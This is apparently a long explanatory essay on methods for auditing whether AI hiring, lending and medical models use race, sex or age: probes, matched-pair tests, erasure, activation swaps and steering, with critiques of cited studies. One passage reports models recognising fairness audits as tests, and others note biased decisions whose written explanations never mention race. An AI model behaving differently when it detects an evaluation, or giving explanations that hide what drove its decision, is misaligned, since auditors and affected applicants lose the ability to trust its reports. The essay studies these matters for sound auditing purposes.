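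The models' accuracy still differed by race. The gap between the highest and lowest AUROC among four racial groups averaged 0.069, and removing race left it almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how often the findings occur and how they appear, and partly to chance in the smaller groups. If they are right, an auditor who finds both a successful probe and an accuracy gap in the same model still hasn't shown that the model used race.

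These results are weaker evidence about discrimination than they look, because the researchers measured a model's use of an attribute by how much accuracy fell when they removed it. If a hiring model scored women lower for no good reason, removing sex would not reduce its accuracy and might improve it. Retraining the output layer also shows only whether a model can predict well without race, and an existing model may use race even if it could predict well without it.

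### Evidence that encoding does matter

Askari and Golnari's November 2026 study, "Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure", found that how strongly a model encoded a patient's sex, race or age did not predict the risk that an outsider could work out that the patient's X-ray was in the training data. "Exposure" in the title means this breach of privacy. The title does not claim that encoding is harmless, and the study's results on fairness are less reassuring.

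They erased the linear information about all three attributes and compared how often the models called sick patients healthy. With one image model, this error was 16.7 percentage points more common for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points more common after. With another model, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap between Black and white patients also shrank, from 9.5 to 4.4 points in the first model, but that change could have been due to chance. For patients over 80, however, the error went from slightly less common than in the comparison group to slightly more common.

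Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing age and two heart conditions did not narrow the gaps between age groups. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared AUROCs, which depend only on how well a model ranks the patients within each group. Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed cut-off, which are what a claimant would care about. If a model lowers every young patient's score by the same amount, the ranking among young patients doesn't change, but more of the sick ones fall below the cut-off.

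The strongest evidence that encoding matters comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained thousands of chest X-ray models with different methods and settings, and probed them for age, race and sex. Among models built for the same task, those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that decide whether a patient is healthy, 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung.

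Choosing the model that encoded the least about patients' attributes gave smaller gaps on X-rays from other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gaps at the original hospital. A buyer comparing versions of a product therefore has good reason to check how much each one encodes about these attributes.

A correlation across models between the strength of the encoding and the size of the fairness gaps does not show that any one model used race. A training method might strengthen the encoding and widen the gaps for separate reasons. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it, and that some use can be medically legitimate, as with sex and breast cancer. Their results are easiest to reconcile with those of Kim and colleagues if the absolute strength of an encoding is weak evidence of use, while a difference between otherwise similar models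 is stronger evidence. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* presents a method for making this comparison, which measures encoding and fairness separately and then checks whether they rise and fall together.

### How much should a positive probe change anyone's mind?

The answer depends largely on how many harmless models would also test positive. Nobody has measured this for hiring or lending models, so the figures here are illustrative.

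Suppose that 200 of 1,000 hiring models use sex in their decisions, so a given model has a 20% chance of using it before any test. Of the models that use sex, 99% encode it detectably, as do 95% of the others. A causal test changes the signal of sex and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose this test is positive for 80% of the models that use sex and 5% of those that don't.

| Result | Models that use sex | Models that do not | Chance that the model uses sex |
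|---|---|---|---|
| Positive probe | 198 | 760 | 21% |
| Negative probe | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Positive causal test | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Negative causal test | 40 | 760 | 5% |

A positive probe result raises the probability that a model uses sex by less than one percentage point, and 958 of the 1,000 models would produce one. The causal test misses a fifth of the models that use sex, far more than the probe does, but a positive result from it is much stronger evidence because few models that don't use sex produce one.

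Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (positive rate among users / positive rate among non-users)

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The probe multiplies these odds by 99/95, or about 1.04, so they barely change. The causal test multiplies them by 80/5, or 16, which raises them to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 95% of models that ignore sex still encode it. If only half did, a positive probe would raise the probability that a model uses sex to 33%, and if only a tenth did, to 71%. The rate could be that low for an attribute that the files barely reveal. An auditor can also lower it by using a stricter test, such as one that counts a result as positive only if the model encodes race more strongly than a network that never learned the task. The X-ray experiments suggest that many models would not meet that standard.

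Even a weak positive result can still rebut a company's claim that its model had no information about applicants' sex.

### Why a negative probe can mislead

In the example, a negative probe result cut the chance that the model uses sex from 20% to 5%, but only because the probe missed 1% of the models that use sex. If it missed 5%, 10 of the 50 models with negative results would use sex, and the chance would be 20%, the same as before the test. A negative result is therefore only as good as the auditor's grounds for thinking that the probe would have found an encoding, and a probe can miss one in several ways.

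The encoding may not be linear. For example, two activations that are each either 1 or −1 might always match for women and always differ for men. If each activation is 1 for half of the women and half of the men, no weighted sum of them separates the groups, so a linear probe does no better than chance. Multiplying them gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and later layers can do this kind of calculation. Like Askari and Golnari, Kim and colleagues found that a small neural network could still recover sex and race after linear erasure, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. When they repeated their test with non-linear erasure, sex and race still mattered least of the five characteristics tested, but a small effect remained.

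Information about a protected attribute can also be spread across so many activations that an auditor misses it. If 400 independent activations each differ between men and women by a tenth of a standard deviation, any one of them predicts sex with an AUROC of about 0.53. Combined with the right weights, they reach 0.92. An auditor who checks them one at a time will find almost nothing, and a probe trained on a few hundred résumés may not learn the weights.

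The most troubling possibility is that the model uses the attribute before the layer that the auditor probes. The earlier screener, which scores applicants at two points per year of experience, would do this if an early layer subtracted half a year from every woman's experience and the model then discarded the number for sex. Every woman would lose a point because of her sex. If men and women were equally experienced, a probe for sex at the last layer would have an AUROC of only about 0.57, which a small audit could not distinguish from chance.

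Probing every layer, with non-linear probes and more files, would catch more such cases and so make a negative result more trustworthy. But it would also find sex in more of the models that never use it, so a positive result would be weaker evidence that the model uses sex.

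## Which tests show that the attribute affects decisions?

A probe changes nothing in the model, so it can't show whether a protected attribute affects decisions. To find that out, an auditor has to change either the applicant's file or the model's activations as it processes the file, then see whether the decisions change. Changing the file requires no access to the inside of the model. Either method could serve as the causal test in the last section's example, which multiplied the odds by 16, provided its false alarms are as rare as the example assumed.

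### Changing the file

A matched-pair test compares a model's decisions on two files that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute, usually the name. The best-known test of human employers dates from 2004, when economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A recruiter would notice the same résumé under two names, but a language model keeps no memory of one file when it reads the next, so an auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

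*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did this with 24,024 pairs of applications, each with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both files the same answer in 94% of the pairs. Of the other 1,396 pairs, it answered yes only to the white name in 953 and only to the Black name in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired yes-or-no decisions, ignores the pairs with matching answers and asks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

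(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap.

Some of the 1,396 changed decisions may have nothing to do with race. A borderline résumé might get a different answer when one white name replaces another, because any change to the text shifts the activations slightly. An auditor can measure how often this happens with a placebo test that swaps names within the same group.

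Commercial models also often give different answers to identical files. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and its main model returned a different score on about two thirds of repeated calls. An auditor has to compare any gap between groups with this noise, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided the spread among six demographic groups by the difference between two repeated runs, got about 2.4, and took this for a substantial disparity. But the spread among six random draws is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance would produce almost all of that ratio.

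### What else a name or a college signals

A clean matched-pair result shows that the changed words affected the decision, but attributing the effect to race takes a further argument. Ten volunteers whom Morla and colleagues showed their 30 names recognised the intended race every time. They also rated the Black-coded names as lower in social status in 56% of cases, and never did so for the white-coded names. A model that rates "Lakisha Washington" lower could therefore be responding to race, class or both.

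An auditor who chooses names that suggest a higher class, to remove the class signal, may also weaken the race signal. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screeners, cites evidence that people associate a name less strongly with a race when it is common among highly educated mothers of that race. Names can also indicate a region or a wave of immigration.

An applicant's college can signal more than race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) compared mortgage applicants from Howard with applicants from Brigham Young University, where, by the paper's figures, 99% of students are affiliated with the Mormon church. A gap between those applicants might reflect religion as easily as race. Karvonen and Marks chose better pairs, matching Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta. The colleges in each pair also had broadly similar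 academic standing.

Stating the applicant's race avoids the ambiguities of names but may test something different. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had Gemma 2B, a small open model, make university admissions decisions. When names signalled race, it admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants in one test set. When the file stated race, it admitted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants. An auditor who ran only one of these tests and applied the result to the other situation would have been wrong about which group was disadvantaged. If the real files contain names but no race field, the test with names is the relevant one, despite its ambiguities.

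### When the audit matters as much as the attribute

The wording and layout of a test can also change its result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, using hiring, lending and triage files that differed only in the name. The models rated files one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

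Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance, so we can conclude only that position mattered at least about as much as demographics. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, found something similar in twenty models that chose between a man and a woman. For favourable outcomes such as promotions, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time and the first candidate 57.2% of the time. An auditor who always lists the man first would therefore confuse the effect of sex with the effect of position.

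Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked one file under four names, they declared a tie every time. Asked later what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also declared ties when the files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may be a sensible response to identical qualifications. Either way, an auditor cannot learn from such a ranking how the model treats applicants who really differ. Mixing candidates of different quality disguised the audit well, and the models then called it a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time.

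Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps, of up to 12 percentage points, by making the task more realistic. Their four open models showed gaps under 2 points when given a bare résumé and an instruction not to discriminate. Adding a company's name, location and culture description raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

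Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations. Besides the 63 changed decisions by Claude 4 Sonnet described earlier, they checked the written justifications of three other commercial models in conditions with significant gaps, using keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o.

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and newer models, so their null result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks. The size of the gap depends on the model and the prompt, and its direction can depend on the attribute. The models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. For a dispute about a particular hiring system, the most useful matched-pair test uses the employer's own prompt, job description and output format.

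### When does a model use a proxy?

A matched-pair test can miss discrimination if the auditor changes the wrong signal. For example, changing names may have no effect if a lender's model relies on zip codes. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposed looking inside the program instead. It defines proxy use of race as an intermediate computation that is both strongly associated with race and able to change the final decision.

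They explain the definition with four versions of a bank. Suppose equal numbers of applicants come from four zip codes. Everyone in W1 and W2 is white, and everyone in B1 and B2 is Black.

- *Explicit use*: the bank reads each applicant's race from the form and lends only to white applicants.
- *Inferred use*: the bank has no race field but lends only to applicants from W1 and W2. The decisions are the same as before.
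- *No use*: the bank lends to applicants from W1 and B1. It could infer race from the zip code, but its rule divides each racial group in half.
- *Masked use*: the bank prefers white applicants but wants equal approval rates. It lends to white applicants who have shown strong interest in a loan, and to Black applicants who have shown little and will probably decline. If half of each group is keen, both groups have an approval rate of 50%.

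The last two banks have identical approval rates for white and Black applicants. A matched-pair test that replaced white zip codes with Black ones at random would also find no average gap at either bank. But only the masked bank first works out whether the zip code is white or Black and then uses the answer.

Datta and colleagues measure the association between a computation X and a protected attribute Z on a scale from 0 to 1:

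association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X,Z) is the total uncertainty about both. Influence is how often the decision changes when the computation's result for one applicant is replaced with its result for another, chosen at random. In the masked bank, the computation "W1 or W2?" has an association of 1 with race. A random replacement changes its result half the time, and every such change reverses the decision, so its influence is 0.5. The third bank's computation, "W1 or B1?", also has an influence of 0.5, but its association with race is 0.

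A whole zip code is harder to classify. It reveals race completely, but race only narrows the zip code to two of the four. In bits, the association is 1 − (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, so whether the third bank passes can depend on the auditor's threshold.

Proxies that meet the definition also appear in real data. Datta and colleagues removed gender from a census dataset and trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of simple tests, to predict who earned over $50,000. The first test was on relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife". People must still judge whether a proxy is acceptable. In a credit dataset, for example, joblessness was associated with gender, but a lender might have a legitimate reason to consider it.

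Their method searches every part of a program, which is feasible for a decision tree but not for a large neural network. It can also miss a proxy made up of many weak signals spread across the program. For a neural network, auditors can use a probe to measure association and intervene on the activations to measure influence, but it is difficult to show that both results concern the same computation.

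### Erasing race

The systems administrator from the first section has activations of 3 for experience and 1 for race, and an equally experienced white applicant has 3 and −1. The biased version of the model scores each applicant at 2 × experience − 1 × race, and the employer interviews anyone who scores at least 6. The table shows how three interventions affect the scores.

| Intervention | Administrator | White applicant |
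|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 |
| Erase: set race to 0 for both | 6 | 6 |
| Swap: exchange their race values | 7 | 5 |
| Steer: subtract 1 from race for both | 6 | 8 |

Erasure tests whether a gap depends on the information that the auditor removes. Here it closes the gap, and 0 lies halfway between the two groups' activations. In a real model, 0 may lie far from both. Suppose the race activation were 11 for Black applicants and 9 for white applicants, and the model added 10 to every score. The original scores would still be 5 and 7, but setting the activation to 0 would give both applicants 16, and the employer would interview nearly everyone.

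Karvonen and Marks ran into a problem of this kind. Setting the race and gender directions to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They therefore moved each file to the midpoint between the groups:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the race or gender direction with length 1, v·u is the file's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. This change was made at every layer and for every piece of the text. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The intervention didn't close the gaps simply by breaking the models, since their scores on a general-knowledge test fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points and average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

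The change after erasure is good evidence that the gaps depended on information along those directions. If erasure had changed nothing, the test would have supported only a weaker conclusion, because the model might have kept a second copy of the information elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

### Swapping race between applicants

Swapping is a matched-pair test inside the model. The auditor runs two applicants' files, copies the race part of the first applicant's activations into the second's, and lets the model finish its calculation. If the second applicant was rejected before the swap and now gets an interview, the copied part was enough to change the result, because the rest of the activations at that point stayed the same.

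*Readable, Faithful, Used* tested swaps on Mistral-7B while the model predicted how demographic groups would answer opinion surveys. The researcher copied activations from the word that named one group into a prompt about another, and checked whether the answers moved towards the first group's real opinions. He tested six combinations of attributes at a layer he had chosen beforehand. Only race combined with political ideology showed an effect that survived correction for multiple tests, even though the model's representation of the differences between those groups was among the least accurate of the six. Survey answers aren't hiring decisions, but the result is another reason not to infer that a model uses an attribute from how well it encodes it.

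### Steering

In steering, the auditor adds a direction d to the activations, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αd

If steering the model along a direction changes its decisions, later parts of the model can respond to that direction. This is limited evidence that the attribute affects real decisions, because the model may respond to a large artificial change but ignore the small differences between real applicants. A response also doesn't imply discrimination. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), steering along a direction for expertise changed hiring rates, as it should in a model that selects for expertise. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which the next section discusses, used steering to test for race effects in credit decisions.

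Cook and Kazinnik used steering to reduce racial gaps in mortgage offers. They gave five open models 197 simulated applications, each in a Black and a white version with the same finances. When the applications included full financial details, the models quoted Black applicants interest rates averaging 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. To build a steering direction, or "control vector", they used pairs of sentences about loan applicants that differed only in the words "Black" and "white", and extracted the main pattern in how the model's activations differed within each pair. Adding this vector reduced the gaps by about a third on average and by up to about 70%. For the largest Llama model, the average gap fell from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points.

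But Cook and Kazinnik chose the vector's sign and strength, and which group's applications to alter, separately for each model to minimise the gap on those same applications. That is reasonable for a remedy, but it is weak evidence of what caused the original gap. The race vector clearly can change interest rates, but many vectors that change interest rates would narrow the gap if tuned this way. A more convincing test would fix the sign and strength in advance, use new applications, and compare the result with that of a random vector tuned just as carefully.

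### Searching for the part that matters

The interventions so far require the auditor to choose which part of the activations represents race. Distributed alignment search instead learns it from swaps. Nguyen and Tan applied it in four steps:

1. They took two applicants and recorded the model's decision on the first applicant's qualifications under the second applicant's name.
2. They ran both original files and swapped a candidate set of directions, called a subspace, from the second applicant's activations into the first's.
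3. They adjusted the subspace until the swap gave the same decisions as the change of name as often as possible.
4. They tested it on new pairs.

The two models tested, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, had clear biases. Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants to university, a gap of about 15 percentage points. LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than white applicants, a gap of over 25 points. The best subspaces predicted the effect of a name change 85% of the time for Gemma's admissions and 84% for its hiring, but at most 72% of the time for LLaMA.

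Next, they either gave every applicant the average values within the subspace or deleted the subspace. The table shows Gemma's acceptance rates, in per cent, from these tests. For the last two rows, they used the subspace from ordinary admissions prompts on applications formatted as bulleted lists.

| Task and intervention | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, none | 58 | 50 | 52 | 62 |
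| Admissions, averaged | 60 | 63 | 62 | 58 |
| Admissions, deleted | 61 | 64 | 65 | 62 |
| Hiring, none | 64 | 62 | 62 | 70 |
| Hiring, averaged | 66 | 68 | 67 | 66 |
| Hiring, deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulleted admissions, none | 42 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Bulleted admissions, averaged | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In admissions, deleting the race subspace and averaging each largely removed Gemma's preference for white applicants, although averaging left a small gap in the other direction. Deleting a random subspace of the same size made the model reject everyone, so the result depended on which subspace was deleted. In hiring, deleting the race subspace did no better than deleting a random one. For LLaMA, averaging reduced the bias in admissions by 32% but didn't work in hiring.

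The subspace from Gemma's admissions decisions also reduced bias in hiring, but it failed when only the layout of the applications changed. An expert who finds a race subspace with one prompt therefore has to retest it on the prompt the employer uses. Karvonen and Marks's directions generalised better. They were computed from invented cases but also worked on real résumés, and when colleges rather than names indicated race. Their models were several times larger than Gemma, and they adjusted one direction per attribute at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan altered 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions at a single layer. Either difference might explain the better result.

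The ambiguity of names also affects alignment search. Nguyen and Tan trained it to reproduce the effect of changing a name, so it may have found a mixture of race, class and whatever else the model associated with the names. Their test with explicitly stated race is consistent with this. Averaging the race subspace reduced the bias in that test, but averaging all the activations at that layer worked about as well, so the test provided no evidence that the subspace represented race in particular.

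### Changing the training instead

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) checks whether encoding and unfairness rise and fall together, which requires retraining the model. The researchers gave a diagnostic model a second output that predicted patients' age. They then varied how strongly this output influenced training to produce versions that encoded age more or less strongly.

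Deliberately changing how models encode an attribute gives better evidence of cause than finding a correlation across models that happen to differ. But it requires the training data and the ability to train many versions of a model, which a rejected applicant will rarely have. It also tests a family of models, so a hospital could still argue that its own version doesn't use age as the others do.

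### When erasure removes lawful information

The screener described earlier scored applicants only on experience, at two points per year. It interviewed more men because men averaged four years of experience and women averaged two. Experience was the model's only activation, so it was the only direction that separated the sexes. Erasing that direction would give everyone the same score and close the gap in interview rates. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that the model had used sex, because the information she removed was experience.

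The less drastic method of Kim and colleagues, which subtracts only what the attribute predicts, would take a year of experience from every man and add a year for every woman. Men and women would then get interviews at the same rate, but equally experienced people would get different scores. A woman and a man with three years of experience each, who both scored 6 before, would score 8 and 4.

A matched-pair test would expose the mistake, because changing only the signal of sex would leave the original model's scores unchanged. Auditors can also reduce the risk by computing the direction from files that differ in the protected attribute but not in qualifications. Even then, a model may represent other things along the same direction. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) compares several ways of removing bias from language models and reports that reducing one bias can make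 others worse.

### When the edited applicant could not exist

An intervention can also produce activations that no real applicant would. In another example from the last section, women had activations of 4 and 2, men had 2 and 4, and the model added them, so everyone scored 6. If an auditor swaps only the second activation between a woman and a man, the woman has 4 and 4 and scores 8, while the man has 2 and 2 and scores 4. No applicant has either combination, and the unedited model treats men and women alike, so the auditor would be wrong to conclude from the swap that sex affects the score by several points.

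Large edits to real models can cause obvious failures, as when Gemma rejected every job applicant. Subtler failures are more dangerous because an auditor can mistake them for findings. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, swapping one component's output moved predictions about groups defined by race and religion away from the target group's real opinions. This swap did worse than swaps of random components in all twelve pairs of groups. An auditor might well have chosen that component for her test, because its outputs reflected real differences of opinion between groups better than chance for all six combinations of attributes.

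An auditor can check for such damage by making random edits of the same size, and by swapping activations between two applicants of the same race. If a same-race swap changes nearly as many decisions as a swap between a Black and a white applicant, the damage causes most of the changes in the cross-race swap, and she shouldn't attribute those to race.

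## Does a hidden representation matter when outcomes are equal?

A matched-pair test sometimes finds no difference between groups even though editing the model's activations reverses nearly every decision. Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, reported such a case in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* in May 2026. Their main model approved mortgages at almost the same rate for Black and white names. When they amplified the internal difference between the two groups, the model rejected nearly all the white-named applicants it had approved. They conclude that auditing decisions alone is not enough. Their conclusion depends on whether the amplified difference is relevant to the applicants the model actually judged.

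### Equal decisions, unequal activations

The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage files. Both files in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They ran the files mainly through Gemma-3-12B and allowed it only two answers, approve or deny.

The model approved 27.27% of the white-named files and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. In 22 pairs it approved only one file, the white-named one in 12 pairs and the Black-named one in 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 83% of the time. Those 22 pairs were only 1.5% of the total, so large effects in opposite directions can't have cancelled out. A small bias is still possible, because the margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 percentage points either way.

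Tripathy and Buckmann then recorded the activations just before the model answered and averaged the difference between the two files in each pair:

μ = average of (h_Black − h_white)

The length of μ grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal and then suppressing it before answering.

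The paper's other measurements suggest a less dramatic explanation. The racial difference, μ, was about 1% of the size of a single file's activations at both layer 24 and layer 46. Since μ was far longer at layer 46, all the activations must have grown roughly in proportion. The final drop may also be a matter of scale, because models of this kind rescale their activations just before answering. The two files' activations became slightly less alike in direction in the last layer, when they should have become more alike if the model had removed the difference between them.

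### Steering approved applicants towards denial

The researchers steered the model with μ, multiplied by up to 40, to see whether the difference could affect decisions. They used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 white-named and 31 Black-named applicants before steering.

| Files steered | Direction | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Towards the Black average | Nearly all, at layers 18 to 24 |
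| Black name, approved | Towards the white average | Few |
| White name, denied | Towards the Black average | Few |
| Black name, denied | Towards the white average | Few |

In the second row, an equally large edit in the opposite direction left most approvals unchanged, so the denials in the first row weren't simply the result of disturbing the model.

Tripathy and Buckmann see the asymmetry as a one-sided latent bias, but they counted reversed decisions, which depend partly on how close each file was to the cut-off. Suppose the approved files were 1 point above it and the denied files 6 points below. If steering towards the Black average lowered every score by 3 points, and steering towards the white average raised every score by 3, the table would look the same, even though the model responded equally in both directions. Steering is also unreliable. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*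 (2026) cites earlier work in which steering vectors built from average differences moved 30% to 50% of inputs the wrong way. A failure to produce approvals is therefore weak evidence that the model can't respond in that direction.

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also treated the names alike. In Qwen, steering mainly reversed decisions about Black-named applicants, the opposite of the asymmetry in Gemma. Steering gave no reliable result in Llama. At the layers where it had an effect, the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability below one half, so steering had damaged its ability to follow the instructions.

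Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found no race feature in Gemma. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that their dictionary of about 16,000 entries was too small. Like any measure based on names, μ may also reflect class. The researchers also found that rewording the instructions or lightly retraining the model could make it favour applicants with white-sounding names.

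### Does a fortyfold push describe any real applicant?

Adding μ once moves the average activations for white-named files to the average for Black-named files. Adding it 40 times overshoots the Black-named average by 39 times the difference between the two averages, and makes the edit about 40% as large as the activations. The smallest edit that Tripathy and Buckmann tried was five times that difference.

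In effect, they had already tested the natural difference by changing the name. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue for this kind of benchmark in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If a researcher replaces all the activations at one layer with those from a second input of the same length, the model produces exactly what it would have for the second input, because the later layers receive nothing else that differs. Replacing only some of the activations can have a larger effect if the rest would have counteracted the change. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, a direction trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as switching the whole review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied learned directions rather than multiplied averages, but the comparison is just as useful here. Changing the name had almost no effect on the mortgage decisions, so nearly all of the steering effect goes beyond what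 the name itself produced.

The excess could come from parts of the model that ordinary applicants never activate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, and they question experiments that multiply features by as much as 15. Such a change may have no effect on later layers, but it can also trigger a dormant pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) analysed this problem for experiments that swap activations between inputs.

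Suppose the résumé screener from the first section gives 2 points per unit of experience and subtracts a point for every unit by which the race activation exceeds 10. The systems administrator, with an experience activation of 3 and a race activation of 1, scores 6. So does the white applicant, with activations of 3 and −1. The natural difference in race activation is 2. Adding it five times to the white applicant's race activation gives 9, and he still scores 6. Adding it 40 times gives 79, and his score falls to −63. The model does contain this penalty, though no applicant has ever incurred it.

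Alternatively, the model may respond in proportion to the push. If 40μ lowers a score by 4 points, μ lowers it by 0.1, which matters only to an applicant within a tenth of a point of the cut-off. Black-named applicants would then face a real but tiny disadvantage, perhaps too small to detect in 1,500 pairs. The published results don't show whether the penalty is inactive at natural size or active but tiny. It would help to measure how pushes of natural size change the scores rather than the decisions.

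### Were the placebo vectors long enough?

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals. They conclude that ordinary variation between names can't explain the main result.

But they report no step that scaled the placebo vectors to the same length as μ. If a same-race vector is a fifth as long as μ, it still changes the model's activations only a fifth as much after both are multiplied by 40. Averaging alone would make these vectors short. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that opposing differences cancel when averaged, and two white names have no consistent racial difference that would remain. The placebo is good evidence that the model systematically distinguishes Black names from white ones, but poor evidence that a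 same-race vector of equal length would have left the decisions unchanged.

The same problem affects a test in which they added vectors from late layers at layer 24. Adding ten times the vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals. They take this as evidence that the late signal remains relevant to decisions, but again they report no rescaling. If the vector from layer 24 had a length of 300 and the one from layer 46 a length of 1,200, multiplying the first by 40 and the second by 10 would give vectors of the same length.

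Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that larger models seemed easier to steer when raw multipliers set the steering strength, but the trend disappeared under better-controlled measurement. They recommend scaling every steering vector to a length of one, setting the steering strength as a share of the activations' size, and comparing each vector's effect with that of random directions.

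A random direction might well have failed to reverse the mortgage decisions. In *Angular Steering* (2025), steering in fully random directions had little or no effect on five of six models. This makes it plausible that μ has a special influence on the model, but it can't replace the missing control, because that study tested refusals of requests and rotated the activations instead of adding a long vector to them.

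### A hazard that output audits miss

The steering result could indicate a risk of future discrimination even if it describes no past applicant. A model that treats names alike in one test may not do so after a lender changes the prompt or adds information. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in hiring models, including Gemma-3-12B, once they added realistic details. But those gaps favoured Black applicants, whereas steering Gemma towards the Black average had produced mortgage denials. The tasks differ, but using the steering result to predict which group the hiring model would disadvantage would have given the wrong answer.

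Llama-3.1-8B treated the mortgage applicants' names alike but did much worse in a test that varied neighbourhoods instead. For *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) built 8,373 pairs from real mortgage applications in five US states. The two versions in each pair had identical finances but different neighbourhoods, which varied in their share of minority residents and had local incomes, relative to the metropolitan area, matched to within 10%. Llama denied the version from the neighbourhood with more minority residents more often in all 15 combinations of state and racial group, by up to 20.6 percentage points.

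A broader audit of decisions found this bias, but steering had given no reliable result for Llama. This case is therefore better evidence for broader output testing than for internal testing.

An audit's result also depends on which outcomes it compares. Mistral-7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rates, but when it denied both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations. Applicants have to address those reasons before reapplying, so two rejected applicants with the same finances could face different burdens.

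A test that finds equal outcomes can also miss small disparities. When Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings, they measured a gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 but couldn't reliably detect a gap of 0.10. They warn that clearing a model in one format doesn't clear it for other formats in which a company might use it.

Internal detection is more clearly useful when another program uses a model's activations directly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models associated florists and nurses with women internally, but some or most of them answered "male" when forced to choose from an ambiguous image. Alignment training, which teaches a model to give acceptable answers, had masked the association without removing it. If a lender fed Gemma's late activations into its own credit model, it would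 bypass the steps that turn those activations into Gemma's even-handed answers. Gemma's approval rates would then be weak evidence that the lender's system was also even-handed.

### A capacity that harmed nobody

The opposing interpretation is that Tripathy and Buckmann found a capacity for bias that the model didn't exercise. A model that distinguishes names can presumably learn to favour some of them, so it is unsurprising that retraining worked. That result is evidence that someone could make the model biased, but only weak evidence about how it treated applicants.

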